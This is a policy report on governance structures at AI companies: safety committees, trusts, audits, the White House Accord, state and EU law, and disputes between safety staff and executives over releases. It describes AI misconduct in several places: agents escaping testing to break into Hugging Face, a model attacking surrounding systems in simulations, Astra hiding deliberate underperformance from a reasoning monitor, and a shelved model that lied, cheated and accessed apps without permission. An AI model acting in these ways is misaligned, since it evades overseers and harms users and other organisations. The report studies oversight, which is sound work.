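A company may have protections it hasn't published, so the absence of published protections is weak evidence of a bad structure. But an engineer at one of these companies can't look up whether the head of safety can lose a bonus for delaying a launch. OpenAI has disclosed the most about its board-level structure, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

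### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after it had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The nine members announced were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, so six worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

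That September the committee became a group of four outside directors, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had left it and that it could now delay launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that the committee would exercise this power "along with the full board", so it's unclear whether the committee could have delayed a launch that the rest of the board wanted.

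The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these conditions, among others:

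- The committee belongs to the Foundation. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings, and receives whatever its directors receive.
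- On safety and security questions, the committee and the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- If the Foundation and the company disagree about the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated, so the second condition lets the committee stop a model that passes every test but still looks dangerous.

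The rule against considering profits is unusual, but probably weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who wants to launch can argue that a delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients or let a less careful rival take the market. Both arguments are about the mission, but they also favour revenue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI also hasn't publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security".

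These conditions are still harder to escape than a safety framework, which OpenAI can rewrite by itself. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

The main structural problem is that the Foundation and the company share directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company. If the company's board approves a risky launch, the Foundation's board, made up of almost the same people, would have to overrule it. The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time, so its right to request resources is of little use unless it exercises that right.

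Later that month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He will observe the company's board meetings without a vote.

The appointment gives the Foundation a second director who isn't on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this as a commitment to meet within a year. California's slightly different wording calls for one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, which Christiano was not. California's attorney general may not care about the difference, since a new director with no history on the company's board is arguably more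 independent.

Christiano also advises the US government's AI testing centre, and will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. That deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it means a small centre can't use one of its best-known experts for much of its main work.

### The advisory group below the committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff group described earlier, is separate from the committee and advises the chief executive on whether to launch. If the chief executive rejected the group's recommendation for stronger safeguards, the committee could overrule that decision, provided it learned of the disagreement. The committee relies heavily on company leadership to brief it, and the advisory group, whose members have the most detailed knowledge, can't block a launch.

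OpenAI has some safeguards against this. Under the Preparedness Framework, it keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive parts. The committee can demand reports and has regular contact with the safety teams. A stronger rule would require OpenAI to send the committee, within a day or two, every recommendation that the chief executive rejects, so that directors wouldn't need to know what to ask for.

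The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it leaves out the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that another model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

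Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, protects its mission through a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, up to a majority. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The terms are as short as those of OpenAI's advisory group, but the chief executive can't use them to replace a difficult trustee because the trustees choose who comes next.

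The trust influences launches only indirectly. If the trustees think the company is taking too much risk, they can choose more cautious directors, who can press the chief executive or appoint a new one. This takes months, while a launch decision may take days. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This power matters more now that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, since new investors may care less about the trust's purpose.

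Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company has since revised, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both approve training and release decisions. The officer also checks that major contracts fit the policy and tells the board about breaches that could lead to a catastrophe. Staff can report a suspected breach to the officer anonymously, or to a director if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic also promises them protection from retaliation.

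In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job of scaling officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His seniority gives the job standing, which the bank studies suggest is useful. He is also hard to intimidate, because dismissing a co-founder over a safety objection would badly damage the company's reputation. But as chief science officer he helps build the models he judges as scaling officer, much like the NASA officials who reviewed work they managed. A founder's shares also create a conflict of interest. If a founder owned $5 billion in shares, a delay that lowered their value by 2% would cost the founder $100 million on paper. Anthropic could reduce these conflicts by having someone with no research duties and no shares prepare the assessment, which the founder would then defend to the board.

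### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR, for example, visited Anthropic for three weeks, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* also describes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods, and gives the evaluators a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises.

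For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It studied whole companies and plans to do so periodically, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model unreleased.

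The companies approved which private information METR could disclose. They have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that a thief could use, but a reader can't tell whether a company withheld a fact because it was dangerous or embarrassing. A good contract would let the company remove a dangerous detail but not change a conclusion, and would let the evaluator say publicly how much the company removed.

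### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
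2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added, except that one internal team may do the work of both the risk staff and the internal auditors. If that team helps design a control, it will later check its own work.

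The accord had no dates until the White House published a schedule in December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

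The auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that hires one on December 31 will have 31 days before the board committee's target date, but Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks even for a rapid review. The first committee meetings will therefore probably take place without audit findings.

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and thinks AI companies should police themselves. The accord could still have an effect, because a company that misses a published deadline has to explain itself to reporters, customers and its own staff. But a company can meet every deadline with a weak auditor, and the schedule doesn't cover who pays the auditor or whether the company can replace one after a bad report. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, were not among the six signatories.

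### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on internal responsibility. A developer that signs its safety chapter has to assign four jobs: overseeing the company's most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance about it. The people doing these jobs need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company should also discourage excessive risk-taking through its incentives and by giving risk staff enough independence. It has to remind workers of its whistleblowing policy every year and may not punish them for taking concerns to the authorities.

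Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance. The law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A product engineer who discovers the same danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. They must pass reports to directors and officers every quarter, which gets warnings past managers who would prefer to suppress them.

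The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably the larger threat.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It leaves the protection of whistleblowers mostly to existing state law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, divides responsibility for compliance between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The Irish subsidiary's board also oversees risk for EU purposes. The section on responsibility gives no job titles, so an employee can't tell from it which person would answer for a failure. Material changes to the framework go to the Foundation's safety committee, and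 OpenAI promises to publish its reasons within 30 days.

Not For Private Gain objects that California can enforce this document but not the stronger Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, for instance, the advisory group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the newer document has no equivalent rule. OpenAI can answer that the newer document refers readers to the framework for detail and that the company still uses both. It's unclear whether a court would treat that reference as part of the enforceable promise. A law that holds companies to their published commitments also gives them a reason to publish weaker ones.

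### A plan for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes that outside auditors check an AI company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

Auditors would see far more than customers do. Depending on the audit, they could interview staff and examine the model's internals, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of how managers made decisions. They could check, for example, whether a company that promises to make safety research a priority gives it only a tiny share of its computing power. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only some of the auditors would see it, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

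The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the third or fourth level, so the accord's auditors will have to assume some honesty on the company's part, and their reports should make clear how much.

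An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. For example, if a company altered a model's safeguards a week after the audit, it could no longer cite the result.

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and the proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. These protections are sensible, but the experiment in Gujarat also changed who chose and paid the auditor, and nobody knows how well the other protections would work without that change.

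Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. They know what access an evaluator needs, and they would gain if companies had to provide it.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, compares companies' safety efforts in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public information and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators in six areas. A panel of eight outside experts then graded each company. The governance indicators mainly cover a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policies.

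Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades combine all six areas, so they are only a rough guide to governance. They also predate the accord, Christiano's appointment and the embedded assessments at OpenAI. The experts can't give credit for protections they don't know about, which gives companies a useful incentive to publish. But a company with a good policy that its managers ignore could outscore one with a better culture and less documentation.

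### Whether anyone uses the powers

Even a full set of documents would show only what people are allowed to do. Some members of Boeing's unit, for example, felt pressure despite having the power to refuse.

OpenAI's committee is one of the few bodies with some public evidence that it has used its powers. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody at the company pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee did this.

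The number of formal requests, two, is hard to interpret. It could mean that the committee is timid, or that staff fix most problems beforehand because they expect the committee to object. Kolter's description of the informal delays fits the second explanation a little better, but he chairs the committee, so his account is not independent.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because the agents escaped during testing, before there was a release for the committee to halt. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have insisted on better monitoring of tests. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on the evaluations involved. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI afterwards assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

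California's agreement requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission. The company could use the report to disclose, without helping criminals or competitors, how often the advisory group recommended a delay, how often the chief executive disagreed, and how the committee responded.

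## Decisions where safety and release conflicted at AI companies

Few disputes between safety staff and executives at AI companies become public, and most of the known ones were at OpenAI or Anthropic. The most famous was about who should run OpenAI, not whether to release a particular model.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

By November 2023, most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit no longer trusted Altman. They dismissed him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They had the legal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors such as Microsoft had no vote.

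More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Many owned shares they hoped to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

People still disagree about how much the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired after the crisis concluded that trust had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

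The legal independence of OpenAI's directors did little to help them once almost all the staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal. But this is weak evidence that commercial interests outweighed safety. The board explained its decision so poorly that an employee could have backed Altman simply because the dismissal looked unfair.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI's products needed the same chips, and because management allocated the computing power, the team had no way to enforce the promise.

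Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received its 20% allocation and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI's promise was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 5% of the total a year later. OpenAI could also have given the safety team very little in the first year and still met a four-year target. A budget protects a safety team better if it sets a fixed amount for each quarter and someone outside management checks that the team receives it.

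OpenAI later disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Axios reported that by August 2026 the head of safety systems and three other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had left. Researchers can continue their work in another team, so a reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean less safety research. But if executives can dissolve a team whenever they like, rules against dismissing its leader offer little protection.

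### When companies interpret their own rules

xAI published a safety framework in August 2025. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The framework made designated staff responsible for risks, but xAI hadn't said whether any of them could block a launch.

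xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, replied that a dishonest model could be more dangerous when it writes and runs software than when it chats. xAI could have had a good reason for the exemption, but it announced the limit before the launch and the exemption only afterwards. An independent reviewer would have asked for the exemption in writing first.

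Gallagher describes a similar dispute at Google. In February 2026 the company released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the tests of the older model applied, then said Google had done additional ones. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The public can't tell whether Google's internal safety bodies had approved that, because Google doesn't publish their decisions.

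OpenAI also faced a dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. In all three cases, the company that wanted to launch the model also decided what its own rule meant.

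### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy said the company would pause development if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. That promise could have forced it to stop while its rivals continued. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the scaling officer proposed policy changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust that elects some of the directors.

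In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others trained AI without strong safeguards, this could result in "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's scaling officer in 2024, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

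Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could trigger a ruinous pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. Gallagher sees the change as proof that companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

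Karnofsky's concern is reasonable, and it also supports making safety decisions independent. When the people who would suffer from a pause also decide whether a model is dangerous, a company can weaken the penalty or give the decision to someone else. Anthropic chose to weaken the penalty, and its scaling officer, a founder who helps build the models, publicly defended the change on competitive grounds, as one might expect from someone with both roles.

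### Astra and the critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release its next major model, Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release. The chief executive had the final say on the launch, but the board's safety committee could halt it.

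OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and delayed a large training run for future versions until August 28. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitors were meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

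OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. The company had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model came out.

With the added protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reserved the strongest hacking help for vetted defenders. Their version completed 92% of requests for code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited, while the standard version completed 2.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

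The system card states that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that "OpenAI leadership" determined the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI's announcements of August 7, September 1 and September 3 don't mention the board's safety committee, so they don't show whether the committee approved the launch, asked for changes or was only told about it.

The launch was controversial partly because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI conceded that if Astra tried this without being told to, "we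 would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't have time to finish its tests.

OpenAI argues in its defence that Astra hid its reasoning mostly when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also points out that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks. But OpenAI released its most capable hacking model while one of its main ways of checking the model was getting weaker. A reviewer with a veto could reasonably have asked for more time.

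The Critical rating is some evidence that OpenAI's safety assessment was independent of its commercial plans. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and OpenAI could have cited this to justify the lower rating. But OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system, and the company chose the stricter rating. The decision to launch is weaker evidence of independence, because executives themselves decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

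Staff may also have had some influence, despite having no formal power. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A threat of mass departures like the one that brought Altman back in 2023 may therefore have favoured caution in 2026. Axios reported that Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called the pause a positive sign.

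### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Jackson reported that Saachi Jain, the company's new head of safety systems, said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do. The chief executive and the safety committee had the same powers as before. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

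OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Few people disputed that withholding the model was right.

This case is only a modest test of the safety team's independence. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new flagship product. Customers also don't want a model that deceives them or uses their applications without permission, so the sales staff may have agreed with the safety team. A better test would be a decision about a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people.

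### Anthropic's November pause

In August, while OpenAI was pausing work on Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It then raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down.

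Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, or longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

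*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's trial is at most about a quarter as long.

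Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, which doesn't show whether the scaling officer, the board or the trust had asked for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared more broadly that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the debut.

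Defenders can reply that the training delay was only one of Anthropic's measures. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed to other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. The delay could also be worthwhile even if the model arrives almost on schedule, for example if better security stops a thief from taking the weights.

Moving more than 100 people to the safety teams is expensive, and it gives those teams staff who know how the models work. It does less to make the teams independent, because Amodei can move the same people back, and those who expect to return may hesitate to criticise their old teams.

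### Two explanations for restraint

One explanation for these pauses is that the internal structures work, and executives complied when testers found a problem and a written rule or a safety team required a response. Another is that executives decide for themselves and choose caution when a delay would do little harm to the business.

A company's decision to pause a dangerous launch is better evidence of strong safety structures when the pause is expensive. Suppose that a company with strong structures stops 90% of dangerous launches, however much money stopping them costs, while a company whose executives decide freely stops 90% when stopping is cheap and 10% when it is expensive. If a company is initially equally likely to be either kind, a cheap pause would leave the probability that it has strong structures at 50%. A single expensive pause would raise that probability to 90%, and a single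 dangerous launch that would have been expensive to stop would lower it to 10%.

The cost of the 2026 pauses is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the company to lose much. One day's price change is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

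The explanation that executives decide fits the sequence of events somewhat better. Anthropic removed its obligation to pause in February, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, then chose to delay training in November. These decisions don't strictly contradict each other, since a short delay differs from an open-ended pause, but the company kept control over when to stop and for how long. OpenAI's framework was the same in February, when the company interpreted an unclear rule in favour of launching GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August, when it slowed Astra.

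The framework mattered in August because it had defined the Critical level and the required response long before Astra existed. But the danger had also grown. Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company. Executives frightened by this might have paused even at great expense. That would reflect well on them, but it wouldn't show that the structure could restrain less cautious successors.

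Better records could distinguish between the explanations.

| What to examine | If the structures work | If executives pause when it is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to delay | Executives accept expensive ones about as often as cheap ones | Executives reject more of the expensive ones |
| Launches by rivals | They have little effect on the length of a delay | Delays shorten when a rival launches |
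| Standards for release | They stay the same after a model fails | The company relaxes them and the model passes |
| Careers of reviewers who object | Much like those of other reviewers | More of them leave or lose staff |

Researchers would have to compare models with similar risks, because safety staff may recommend longer delays for more dangerous ones. They would also need to study many decisions, because a company that accepts only half of expensive recommendations to delay a release would still accept three out of three by chance about 12.5% of the time.

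### Vetoes and overrides that nobody hears about

A company has little reason to publicise a successful veto, because doing so would reveal to competitors what it was building and to customers that a model had failed. Safety staff may also persuade a product team to fix a problem months before launch, so that no veto is needed.

Outsiders can easily miss a case where executives override a safety warning, because if no accident follows, it looks like an ordinary launch. The people who know about the warning usually owe the company confidentiality and may own its shares. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported it. Resignations are easier to see, but people also resign for better pay, to start companies or because they are tired.

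These gaps can make very different companies look alike. Suppose safety staff at each of two companies recommend ten delays a year. One company accepts nine and the other accepts two, but each announces only one, so the public sees one responsible decision at each. If a former employee then reveals the delay that the first company rejected, that company will look worse than the second.

Outside evaluators could help fill the gaps by counting safety recommendations and executives' responses to them, without publishing technical secrets. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson, and OpenAI also has evaluators inside the company. The count would be most reliable if evaluators received each recommendation when the chief executive did, before anyone knew whether the company would follow it.
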